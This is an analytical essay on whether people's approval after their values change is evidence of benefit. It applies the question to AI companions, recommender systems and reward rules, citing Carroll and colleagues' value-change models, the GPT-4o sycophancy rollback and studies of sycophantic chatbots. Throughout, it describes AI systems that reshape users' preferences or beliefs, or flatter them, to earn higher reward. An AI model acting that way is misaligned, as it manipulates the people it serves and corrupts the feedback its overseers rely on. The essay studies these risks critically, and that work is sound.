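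Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and good for her from another. Once a transformative experience has given someone such a preference, what she prefers may be better for her, as she now is, than the alternative. Yet her earlier self might have been better off undergoing a different transformation. Terlazzo argues that this holds on all the most widely defended accounts of wellbeing.

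For Ines this could mean that taking her companion away in year 10 would harm her, even though she would have been better off in year 0 joining a choir and making friends there. The town could then protect the companions people already have and discourage teenagers from getting one, without contradicting itself. Her approval is relevant to both policies, but it is much better evidence for the first.

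### Why the later person deserves a hearing

There are reasons not to ignore the approval of changed people. Ines knows from experience what her life with the characters is like, whereas her younger self could only guess, and she has to go on living it. It is also insulting to treat a person's considered view of their own life as a symptom.

Disabled people have long been told something similar. In *Against Intuitive Horribleness*, Reynolds discusses how others discount disabled people's reports of their own wellbeing, and suggests that the fault may lie in the outsiders' intuition that such lives must be horrible. This matters for Harman's argument because another of her main examples is parents deciding whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. She argues that parents who refuse might later reasonably be glad they did, but that they should still choose the implant. She assumes that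 being deaf is considerably worse than hearing, which she acknowledges is controversial. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept everything she says about gladness and still disagree about the implant.

If people would have approved of whatever change happened, their approval is not evidence that the change was good. Anyone who thinks the change was bad still needs a separate reason.

The earlier self also has attachments. In year 0 the people of the town loved their friends and could hardly identify with someone who would rather talk to a machine. They would probably have disapproved of the change even if it would be good for them. If attachment makes approval afterwards weaker evidence that the change was good, it must also make disapproval beforehand weaker evidence that it was bad.

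In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that a woman can decide rationally about motherhood by relying on what mothers say about its value. She considers the objection that mothers may mistake their gladness that their children exist for a sign that having them was a good choice. Asking about particulars is one way to reduce this problem. Ines's overall verdict may be less informative than her answers about whether she is bored, whom she rings when she is ill, and when someone last needed her help.

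### When approval is evidence

Approval is strong evidence that a change was good if people would have withheld it had the change been bad. It is weak evidence if they would have approved either way. Probability theory makes this precise by comparing how likely approval is in each case:

ratio = probability of approval if the change was good ÷ probability of approval if it was bad

Multiplying the odds that the change was good by this ratio gives the new odds. The calculation for disapproval is the same, but uses the probabilities of disapproval. The figures below are invented, and each row starts from even odds, a 50 per cent chance that the change was good.

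| | Approve if good | Approve if bad | Chance it was good, given approval | Chance it was good, given disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up smoking | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Preferring AI characters | 85% | 80% | 52% | 43% |
| Approval almost automatic | 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |

In the first row the ratio is 9, so an ex-smoker being glad should be strong evidence that the change was good. In the second it is about 1.06, so Ines's approval should hardly change anyone's mind. In the third, nearly everyone approves whether the change is good or bad, so one person's approval is weak evidence but a refusal is strong evidence. The researcher might learn more there from the 60 who regret switching than from the 340 who don't. She would first have to check that the 60 weren't simply nostalgic, because people who would complain about a good change as readily as a bad one are no more informative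 than people who would approve of either.

The hard part is estimating how many people would approve of a bad change. It helps to know which values they use to judge it. A woman who takes up running can judge it by whether she sleeps better, which she wanted before she started, and she could easily conclude that running was a waste of time if her sleep did not improve. Approval is weaker evidence when the change produced the values by which people now judge it, or when they have become attached to what it brought. The researcher can also look for a similar change that almost everyone agrees was bad. If members of a sect that took their savings express the same kind of gratitude for having joined, that gratitude is poor evidence that a change was good.

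The calculation assumes that a change can be good or bad for people whatever they think of it, which some philosophers would deny. On the view that what is good for people is the satisfaction of their desires, being satisfied afterwards is part of what makes a choice good, as Harman notes. But if only the desires people end up with count, it is hard to tell on this view which version of the town is better for Ines, who would be satisfied in both.

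### From one person to a town

Most of these arguments are about someone making a choice, or about an official deciding whether to nudge her. In the town, people chose to talk to a character one evening and then again on another, but nobody decided that friendship should matter less. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes love as changing people in the same gradual way. Smiling at a new acquaintance is not transformative, and neither is having coffee or dinner, but decades later the two people share something they could not have imagined when they met. If values drift by such small steps, there is no moment when the earlier self could have weighed the two lives and refused the new one.

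Approval from 340 people is also weaker evidence than 340 independent verdicts would be, because these people have been talking to similar characters from the same firm and to each other. Independent verdicts would add up even if each were weak evidence. But if one influence made all of them approve, the 340th approval adds almost nothing to the evidence from the first.

A new mother usually has friends without children, whose lives show her roughly how she might have lived. They can also tell her if they think she has become dull. Ines still has the 300 neighbours who put friendship first, but as they die, children who grow up with the characters will replace them. Those children will know the new life better than anyone but won't have experienced the old one, so each year it will be harder to follow John Stuart Mill's proposal to consult people who have experienced both.

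The 340 may also recommend the characters to the next town, reasoning that they are reasonably glad of them and are not special, so other people should do the same. Harman examines a similar argument that some deaf adults make against giving babies implants. She thinks it wrongly moves from what it is reasonable to prefer now to what it was reasonable to prefer before. The 340 have good reason to be glad of companions they have known for ten years, but people in the next town have no such companions yet, so they would need to know whether their lives would go better with them.

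## Choosing which values do the judging

Ines would rate whichever life she ended up with at 8 out of 10 and the other far lower. One way to resolve this is to decide whose ratings count: those of Ines in year 0, those of Ines in year 10, or some mixture. Anyone who trains an AI system to do what people want faces the same choice, whether they notice it or not. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. The assistant can't obey both requests. If its training rewards it for her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about her diet, and she would end up truly satisfied.

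### A model in which values can change

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, a reward function scores each step the system takes, and the system learns to maximize the total score. The reward function represents what people want, and it normally stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change. In their model, the person is in some "cognitive state" at each step, which determines how they would score any action the system might take. The system's actions affect the world, but they can also change the person's cognitive state, so that the same action gets a different score.

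They call this a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, each written θ (theta)
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the system does a
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in state θ gives to that step

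An ordinary decision process has only one θ. Here there are several, and each can be used to score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different state. The score of step t under θ is r(θ, t). To add up the scores, we first have to choose which θ to use for each step.

The choice of which values to judge by would not matter if one policy, a plan for what the system does in each situation, were best according to every set of values θ the person could come to hold. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists.

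In the model, a cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current techniques for learning what people want can't cleanly separate them. The model therefore covers more than value change, and some of its examples are partly about belief.

Other researchers had already built formal models of AI systems that can influence the preferences they serve. Most of them had tried to remove the influence or had assumed an answer suited to one application. Carroll and colleagues added a common notation for comparing the possible answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether preferences should be the target of alignment at all. The workshop paper *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) also treats values as something the system can change, and adds limits on how far it may change them.

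### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues' main example has one user, Bob, and an AI system that decides at each step whether to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he goes back to normal. The original Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even in a future where he has come to believe them, while Bob the conspiracy theorist always wants to see them, even in a future where he no longer does.

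| Score for one step | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original values | +10 | −100 |
| By the conspiracy theorist's values | −100 | +100 |

These are the numbers Carroll and colleagues give for a second story that they describe as mathematically identical to Bob's.

Suppose each step gets the score that Bob would give it at the time. The original Bob scores the first exposure at −100. From then on he is a conspiracy theorist and scores every further exposure at +100. The totals are −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, compared with 10, 20 and 30 for leaving him alone. So over three or more steps, the system scores highest by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Over a hundred steps, it would score 9,800 for doing so and 1,000 for leaving him alone.

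The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove something similar for cases with two sets of values and no way back from the second to the first. If the person's long-run average score is higher after the change than it could be without it, then this rule favours the change over a long enough period, because the loss from changing happens only once and the higher scores continue indefinitely.

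The original Bob may have understated his objection to becoming a conspiracy theorist, but rescoring the first exposure at −10,000 would not settle the matter. The conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in reply, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the two could keep doing this forever. Adding the scores also assumes that both Bobs use the same units, which was the problem with adding up Ines's ratings.

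Three other rules give these totals over three steps:

| Whose values score every step | Show the theories each time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's values at the end | +300 | +30 |
| Bob's values at the start | −300 | +30 |
| The values Bob would have had without the system | −300 | +30 |

Judging by final values is even worse for Bob than judging by his values at each moment. His final values score everything, including the first exposure, so the system gains by making him a conspiracy theorist. It would do this even if it had only one step, because +100 is more than +10. Roughly the same thing would happen if someone took the 85 per cent approval in the town as the standard and built a system to maximise it. Under the other two rules, the system leaves Bob alone. Those rules agree because he would have stayed as he was without the system.

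### Eight rules

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. In the table, θ₀ is the person's state at the start, θₜ the state at step t, and θₙ the state after the last of n steps. P is a probability under the system's policy, and P₀ is the same probability if the system does nothing. The sums run over all the steps and are expected values when outcomes depend on chance.

| Rule (the paper's name) | Formula | Idea | How it fails |
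|---|---|---|---|
| Values at each moment (real-time reward) | Σ r(θₜ, t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| Final values (final reward) | Σ r(θₙ, t) | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial values (initial reward) | Σ r(θ₀, t) | The system gains nothing from changing values if the new ones don't count | Can lock people in, and can still change them |
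| Values without the system (natural shifts reward) | Σ P₀(θₜ = θ) · r(θ, t), summed over t and θ | People should be able to change as they would have anyway | Gives up on improving those values, and can still lead to bad influence |
| Values at each moment, with no influence (constrained real-time reward) | Σ r(θₜ, t), but only if P(θ₀ … θₙ₋₁) = P₀(θ₀ … θₙ₋₁) | Pleasing people is safe if their values develop as they would have anyway | Often leaves little except doing nothing |
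| One step at a time (myopic reward) | r(θₜ, t), maximised separately at each t | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Influence can pay off at once, and the system is less capable |
| One chosen set of values (privileged reward) | Σ r(θ*, t) | One set of values is the right one | Someone has to say which, and serving it can still change the person |
| Improvement by every reachable set of values (ParetoUD) | Σ r(θ, t) ≥ the same sum for doing nothing, for every reachable θ | No version of the person should lose out | Often permits only doing nothing |

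Judging by initial values protected Bob because he didn't start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he had, the same rule would have the system show him conspiracy theories forever. Even if he somehow stopped believing them and asked it to stop, the system would earn the most reward by converting him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot built to please a user as he was on the first day might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he endorsed then but would have come to question. Asking people for their values again every year may not help, because someone who is locked in will probably give the same answer.

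Judging by the values Bob would have had without the system works better in this case. If the system leaves Bob alone after he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he returns to normal after one step, so the system would show him the material once and then stop.

But neither rule helps Derek, in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. Judged by his initial values, each step is still a success, so the system does best by making him a poet and keeping him one. Judging by the values he would have had without the system leads to the same result, because he would have gone on wishing to be a poet. His values change as a side effect of the system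 giving him what he originally wanted.

Planning one step at a time fails in a more familiar way. The system has no reason to avoid clickbait, which pleases a reader now but leaves him disillusioned with the recommendations later. Planning further ahead would account for that disillusionment, but it would also reward slow campaigns of persuasion, as it did with Bob.

The eighth rule requires unanimity, so a policy passes only if it does at least as well as inaction by every set of values the person could reach. The system must then choose a passing policy that no other passing policy beats, where beating means doing at least as well by every set of values and better by at least one. Inaction always passes, because it does as well as itself. In Bob's case, by his original values, each exposure lowers a policy's score by 110 points relative to inaction, so even one exposure makes a policy fail.

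There are so many vetoes because "reachable" includes values that the person doesn't hold and may never hold, as long as the system could produce them. A very persuasive system that could turn people into all sorts of fanatics would need the approval of every one of those possible fanatics before doing anything. In the town, a scheme to get neighbours to eat together once a week would be vetoed if the characters could make even one person think that an evening away from them was wasted. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule becomes trivial. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge how conservative it is, and suggest that if the rule permits only inaction, people should ask whether to build the system at all. That question is useful before a product launches, but much less so ten years later.

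Even unanimous improvement can look doubtful. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the system can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. This passes the test, but Charlie's score for his own situation drops from −1 to −5, because he is more anxious and still missing his target. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

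### Giving every self a share

Pettigrew, whose repairs to the nudge test came up earlier, has a more conciliatory proposal in his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). A person facing a decision should give some weight to the values of her past, present and future selves:

value of an option = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₖuₖ

Here each u is how good the option is by one self's values, each w is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. No self has a veto, and the weights can be set so that no single self decides the answer.

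A simplified version for Bob gives his original values a weight of w and the conspiracy theorist's values a weight of 1 − w. Over three steps, doing nothing is worth 330w − 300, and showing him the theories at every step is worth 300 − 600w. The system should therefore leave Bob alone only if w is more than about 65 per cent, so with equal weights it should convert him.

The main objection is that the formula doesn't supply the weights. The original Bob would presumably give the conspiracy theorist very little weight, and the conspiracy theorist would do the same to him. If either of them sets the weights, he settles the result in favour of his own values before the averaging starts. If someone else sets them, that person needs a reason for favouring one Bob over the other, or for weighting them equally.

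It is also unclear which selves should get a weight. If the system leaves Bob alone, the conspiracy theorist never exists, and perhaps a self who never exists should not count. If only the selves who would exist under an option get to judge it, doing nothing is worth 30 whatever the weights, and the system should leave Bob alone if w is above 45 per cent. With equal weights, the verdict therefore depends on whether a self who would never exist counts.

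### Limits on how much people may change

Kanwal and Tran take a different approach, which is to restrict how much a system may change people without first settling which changes are good. They compare people's values under the system with their values under a baseline policy, and measure the distance between the two at each step:

gap(t) = distance between expected values at t with the system and expected values at t under the baseline policy

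A policy is acceptable only if the gaps add up to no more than a budget B and no single gap exceeds a maximum δ.

Suppose the townspeople also rated the importance of friendship out of 10 every year, and the average fell steadily from 7 to 3 over the ten years. Suppose also that B is 15 and δ is 2.5. Whether the characters broke the limits depends on what would have happened without the characters.

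| Estimate for the town without the characters | Gap in year 10 | Sum of gaps, years 1 to 10 | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stays at 7 | 4 | 22 | No |
| Average falls steadily to 5 | 2 | 11 | Yes |

The ratings that the researcher collected are the same in both rows. Only her estimate of a town that never existed is different.

Kanwal and Tran present δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline at any one time. A system could move people by two points overnight and stay within that limit. A speed limit would cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next. The formula also compares expected values, so it could show no gap for a system that is equally likely to make someone much fonder of friends or much less fond of them.

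These limits are still useful because they leave time to notice problems and don't rely on anyone's approval. But they also block good changes of the same size. A chatbot that talked a town out of its racism in a month might exceed them, and Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient where people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. Another of their conditions is that the person would endorse the whole course of events from the standpoint they hold at the end. This is close to the final-values rule, and a converted Bob would easily meet it, so the limits would have to prevent the conversion.

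### What people would have valued anyway

Most of these proposals need an estimate of how values would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues define the natural development of a person's values as the probability of each possible sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on when the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities. Three of the eight rules use the do-nothing policy in their formulas: values without the system, the ban on influence, and unanimous improvement. Calculating the gap in *Constructive Alignment* also requires a baseline policy.

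Judging by values at each moment or by final values also requires such an estimate, though less obviously. To say that influencing Bob is better than leaving him alone, someone has to know how he would have rated the outcomes if left alone. Calculating Pettigrew's average requires the values of future selves under every option, including the one where the system does nothing. Judging by initial values requires only a record of them, which is an advantage if someone kept one.

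It can be hard to say what doing nothing would be, because a news feed, for example, has to show something. For the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction because a recommender based on users' upvotes would serve it by default, though they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one. For the town, the baseline might be no characters, or characters that nobody had tuned to keep people talking. Comparing the town with the first baseline would show how the technology affected people's values, and comparing it with the second would show the effect of the firm's tuning.

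Knowing what people would have valued without the system doesn't settle which values to judge by either. If they would have become lonelier and more suspicious of each other, those values are a poor guide to how they should live.

### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

Carroll and colleagues' second example is Diana, who is tired and doomscrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her in peace. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised and feels energised, she wants them, including on future days when she will be tired and won't want them. Her case has the same numbers as Bob's table, with "nudge Diana" in place of "show conspiracy theories".

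Many people who would leave Bob alone would want to nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues note that this could be paternalistic, since she may be right to want some peace. But if it is right to protect Bob and to nudge Diana, no rule that uses only the numbers can get both cases right. Final values favour influence in both cases, and initial values favour it in neither.

One reply is that the numbers must leave something out. Conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is mostly good for people, so a complete model would represent the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly relies on an incomplete description, but doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant in practice. A social media feed affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and its designers can't write a separate rule for each. Anyone who gives this reply also concedes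 the main point, because the missing information is exactly the kind of reason that the eight rules lack, and better mathematics wouldn't supply it. Carroll and colleagues prove that anyone who has chosen a rule can rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a single fixed reward function, but the proof doesn't help with choosing the rule.

So a rule that uses only the values of the people concerned needs a further reason for preferring some of those values to others. For Bob, the reason might be that his new outlook rests on falsehoods, and Kanwal and Tran have a separate condition against making people's factual beliefs less accurate. For Diana, it might be her health, or whether she helped bring about the change. The town's case is harder, because someone can prefer an AI character to her friends without getting any fact wrong. Lonely people may have found good company, or a firm may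 have tuned its characters to keep users talking, and both histories could produce the same scores at every step.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would look for the reason in the system's social role. They propose holding AI systems to standards suited to that role, such as general-purpose assistant. Everyone with a stake would negotiate and agree on the standards. A standard for companions could forbid discouraging people from seeing their friends, whatever users came to want. But the negotiators would bring their own values, so the town might well agree on one standard in year 0 and a different one in year 10.

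## When the curator is rewarded for approval

Companies seldom have a record of the values people held before they used an AI system, and can only estimate the values they would have held without it. This makes it hard to train the system to serve either set of values. Companies instead train on the data they can collect, which is mostly what current users click on, rate highly or say they like.

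This makes approval weaker evidence. In the town, 340 of the 400 switchers approved of having switched. If the firm had spent those ten years testing versions of its characters and keeping the ones users approved of, people would approve of nearly all the surviving versions, whether those versions were good or bad for them. That would bring the earlier ratio close to 1.

### Four signals

The crudest way for a company to measure approval is to record what people do. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes the algorithm that ranked posts on Twitter in April 2023, which predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. More careful methods are to ask people to rate single items or to survey them about their satisfaction with the service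 as a whole. The most careful is to ask them to reflect on whether they are glad of how the service has affected their lives.

| Signal | Question it answers | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time and clicks | Did she keep going? | She scrolls until two in the morning and wishes she hadn't |
| Ratings | Did she like this answer? | She likes being told that her sister started the quarrel |
| Satisfaction surveys | Is she content with the service? | She is content because she no longer expects friends to call |
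| Stated reflective approval | Thinking it over, is she glad of it? | She judges by values that the service gave her |

Each signal in the table can catch some mistakes that the one above it misses. But all four depend on the person as she is when she answers, so a system that changes her can raise any of them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two ways the signals influence a system. During training, the company combines several signals into the reward that the model learns to maximise. Before a release, it also runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those for the old one. So even a company that never trains on ratings selects for approval if it releases whichever version users like better.

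### Moving half the people

Suppose a service has 100 users and a choice of two policies. Policy A leaves their tastes alone and satisfies 70 per cent of them. Policy B gives half of them a new taste that it can satisfy 95 per cent of the time, and satisfies 70 per cent of the other half.

| | Tastes left alone | Tastes moved | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 people at 70% | Nobody | 70% |
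| Policy B | 50 people at 70% | 50 people at 95% | 82.5% |

If the company scores the policies on approval, B wins. The calculation doesn't include what the 100 people wanted at the start, so B would win even if all of them had wanted to keep their old tastes.

More generally, if a policy moves a share m of the people from a taste it satisfies at rate a to one it satisfies at rate b, then

average satisfaction = a + m(b − a)

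Changing people's tastes therefore raises the score whenever the new taste is easier to satisfy, whether or not it is a better taste. In the town, human friends cancel dinners, take offence and move away, so a taste for AI characters is probably easier to satisfy than a taste for human friends.

A company that tries twenty versions of a product and keeps the one with the best score could end up with policy B even if nobody there had thought about changing people's tastes.

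Policy B isn't necessarily bad, either. A music service might introduce people to jazz, which they come to love and which it happens to recommend well. Good teachers do much the same. But the score would be 82.5 whether the change was good or bad.

A more careful signal helps up to a point. Suppose the company switches to stated reflective approval, and 20 of the 50 people whom policy B moved say they regret it. If they count as dissatisfied, policy B satisfies 95 per cent of the other 30, which is 28.5 people, plus 35 of the 50 it left alone. Its score drops to 63.5 per cent, below policy A's.

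But the company may also have a policy C, which moves the same 50 people to a different taste that is just as easy to satisfy and that only two of them regret. C scores 80.6 per cent, so it beats A. With the better survey, the company has dropped a change that people regretted and chosen one that they approve of. They may approve because the change was good for them, or because the new taste leaves them no reason to object. Improving the survey further would remove more of the regretted changes, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

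A company could also raise its score by serving people's existing tastes better. If policy A satisfied 85 per cent of people, it would beat both B and C. So rewarding approval leads a company to change people only when it can change them and doing so is easier than serving their existing tastes well.

### People who click and would rather not

Milli and colleagues tested how far Twitter's engagement signal departed from what people said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users. For each user, they collected the ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

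The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary), and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Yet users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. Earlier randomised experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, so time spent was a poor guide to what they said they wanted to read.

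Milli and colleagues also worked out what each user would have seen if the feed had shown the tweets they said they valued most. That feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility. But it may also have contained more tweets that agreed with the user's existing views, which is a drawback if people ought to hear from the other side. The study audited tweets and users' immediate reactions to them, so it doesn't show whether the tweets had a lasting effect on anyone's attitudes.

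People may also keep using a product that they wish didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with real money on more than 1,000 US college students. They first asked active users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which looks like strong approval.

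They then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the same university, which they said they would do if they recruited two-thirds of the students there. This time, 60 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users were willing to pay for this. On average, people would have paid $24 to have everyone, including themselves, off TikTok and $6 for Instagram.

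The two answers are consistent because they compare using the app with different things. People miss out if they leave alone, but not if everybody else leaves too. In the model that Bursztyn and colleagues use, the TikTok averages imply that being off the app while others were on it was $79 worse than nobody being on it (the $55 plus the $24). When they asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out. The same method gave a clearly positive value for map apps, where there is much less to miss out on, so it doesn't automatically make people seem to dislike a product.

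The percentages may not hold for users in general. Only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46 per cent for Instagram, chose to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been more tired of the apps than most users. But even a modest percentage would show that people can use a product without endorsing it. Someone in the town might talk to a character every evening because her neighbours are all at home talking to theirs, and she might gladly pay to have all the characters removed, including her own. The firm would count her as a satisfied customer based on its usage figures, although her values hadn't changed.

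### Rewarding agreement

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy here means agreeing with or flattering users too much. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt something was slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch the update because users had responded well. It later described that decision as "the wrong call" and began withdrawing the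 update on 28 April.

In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a comment collected in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he doubts that anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong.

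The episode is good evidence that approval can mislead a company about its own product, but weaker evidence that ratings were the cause, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and was giving an early assessment of its own mistake. User feedback also helped alert the company within two days of the release. People do notice flattery when it is crude enough. A version that became slightly more agreeable every month might not have caused such alarm, though this is speculation.

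Experiments can isolate the effect of agreement better than a product launch can. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 models requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time.

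In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that took either that person's side or the other side.

| | Effect of a chatbot that agreed, compared with one that disagreed |
|---|---|
| Belief in having been in the right (7-point scale) | About 1 point higher |
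| Willingness to apologise or make amends (7-point scale) | About half a point lower |
| Rated quality of the chatbot's answers | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using it again | 13% higher |

In another experiment, participants trusted a reply more when researchers told them a person had written it, but the reply affected their judgement just as much either way. Asking people whether the chatbot seemed fair wouldn't have helped much either. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues reports that people described the two chatbots as objective about equally often.

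The preprint also gives the disagreeing chatbot's instructions, which were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared a flattering chatbot with a harshly critical one, and people's preference for the flattering one is unsurprising. They might have liked a tactful chatbot better than either. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that people often took neutral replies as agreement. In the live experiment, nobody had judged the quarrels independently, so some users may have been in the right, and the critical chatbot may have persuaded them to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

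Even so, a company that trained on these ratings would have rewarded the chatbot that left people less willing to make up with others. The experiment measured what people intended to do after a single conversation. We don't yet know whether years of such conversations would lead someone to care less about making up with people.

### What Claude's users rated highly

The closest thing to evidence from everyday use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", which a conversation has if it could give the user false beliefs, or if the user hands moral judgements or value-laden decisions over to the assistant. For example, a user might repeatedly ask whether his partner is a bad person and accept the verdict, or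 send his partner messages exactly as the assistant wrote them.

The potential is not itself harm. Sharma and colleagues note that doctors have it too, because patients depend on them for both treatment and an understanding of their illness. The researchers used a Claude model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe kind, the potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of them. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind.

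To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average.

They then looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. Ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users seemed to have made value judgements or taken actions that weren't true to their own values.

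Sharma and colleagues suggest that the low ratings of conversations in which an AI system interfered with users' values may partly reflect how those conversations were identified. A reader of a transcript can't see someone's real values, so the researchers relied partly on signs of regret, such as the user saying "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who regret a conversation tend not to rate it highly, so the low ratings don't establish that people generally resent such interference. For false beliefs, the signs included acting on the belief, which doesn't require regret, and most of those users went on believing.

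To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose an assistant distorts the value judgements of 100 people, and 60 per cent of all conversations get a thumbs-up.

| | People | Thumbs-up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and say they regret it | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Never notice | 90 | 63 | 70% |
| Everyone affected | 100 | 64 | 64% |

A study that detects cases by regret finds only the first row and reports a rating far below average, when the true figure is slightly above average. Anyone who approved of a change in their own values would be in the second row, so the study's method could not have found the people who matter most here. Sharma and colleagues found no actual distortion of value judgements in the week of December conversations, but they warn against taking this as evidence that there was none.

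The high ratings for conversations with mere potential may also have an innocent explanation. Users overwhelmingly asked for these verdicts and scripts, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings may reflect a robust human wish to defer to others. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

High ratings also often affect a model's behaviour only indirectly, because companies train a separate preference model to predict which responses people will prefer and use its predictions as a reward. The researchers had Claude write 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing the responses that a standard Anthropic preference model scored highest made little difference to how often the answers were disempowering. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but a neutral reward doesn't discourage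 the behaviour either.

### Whether changed feeds change people

Policy B assumes that a system can move half its users to a new taste, but several large field experiments give reason to doubt that this is easy. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change detectably. In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced what people saw from like-minded sources by about a third, also with no measurable effect on their attitudes.

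Two more recent papers on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. People's feelings about the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to the algorithm or to a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved opinions on some political questions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. People had started following conservative activists while the algorithm was on, and they kept following them afterwards.

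This asymmetry might explain some of the earlier null results. Facebook's users had already spent years with a ranked feed, so switching it off tested whether any effect wore off within three months. It couldn't show whether there had been an effect. But the platforms and years also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

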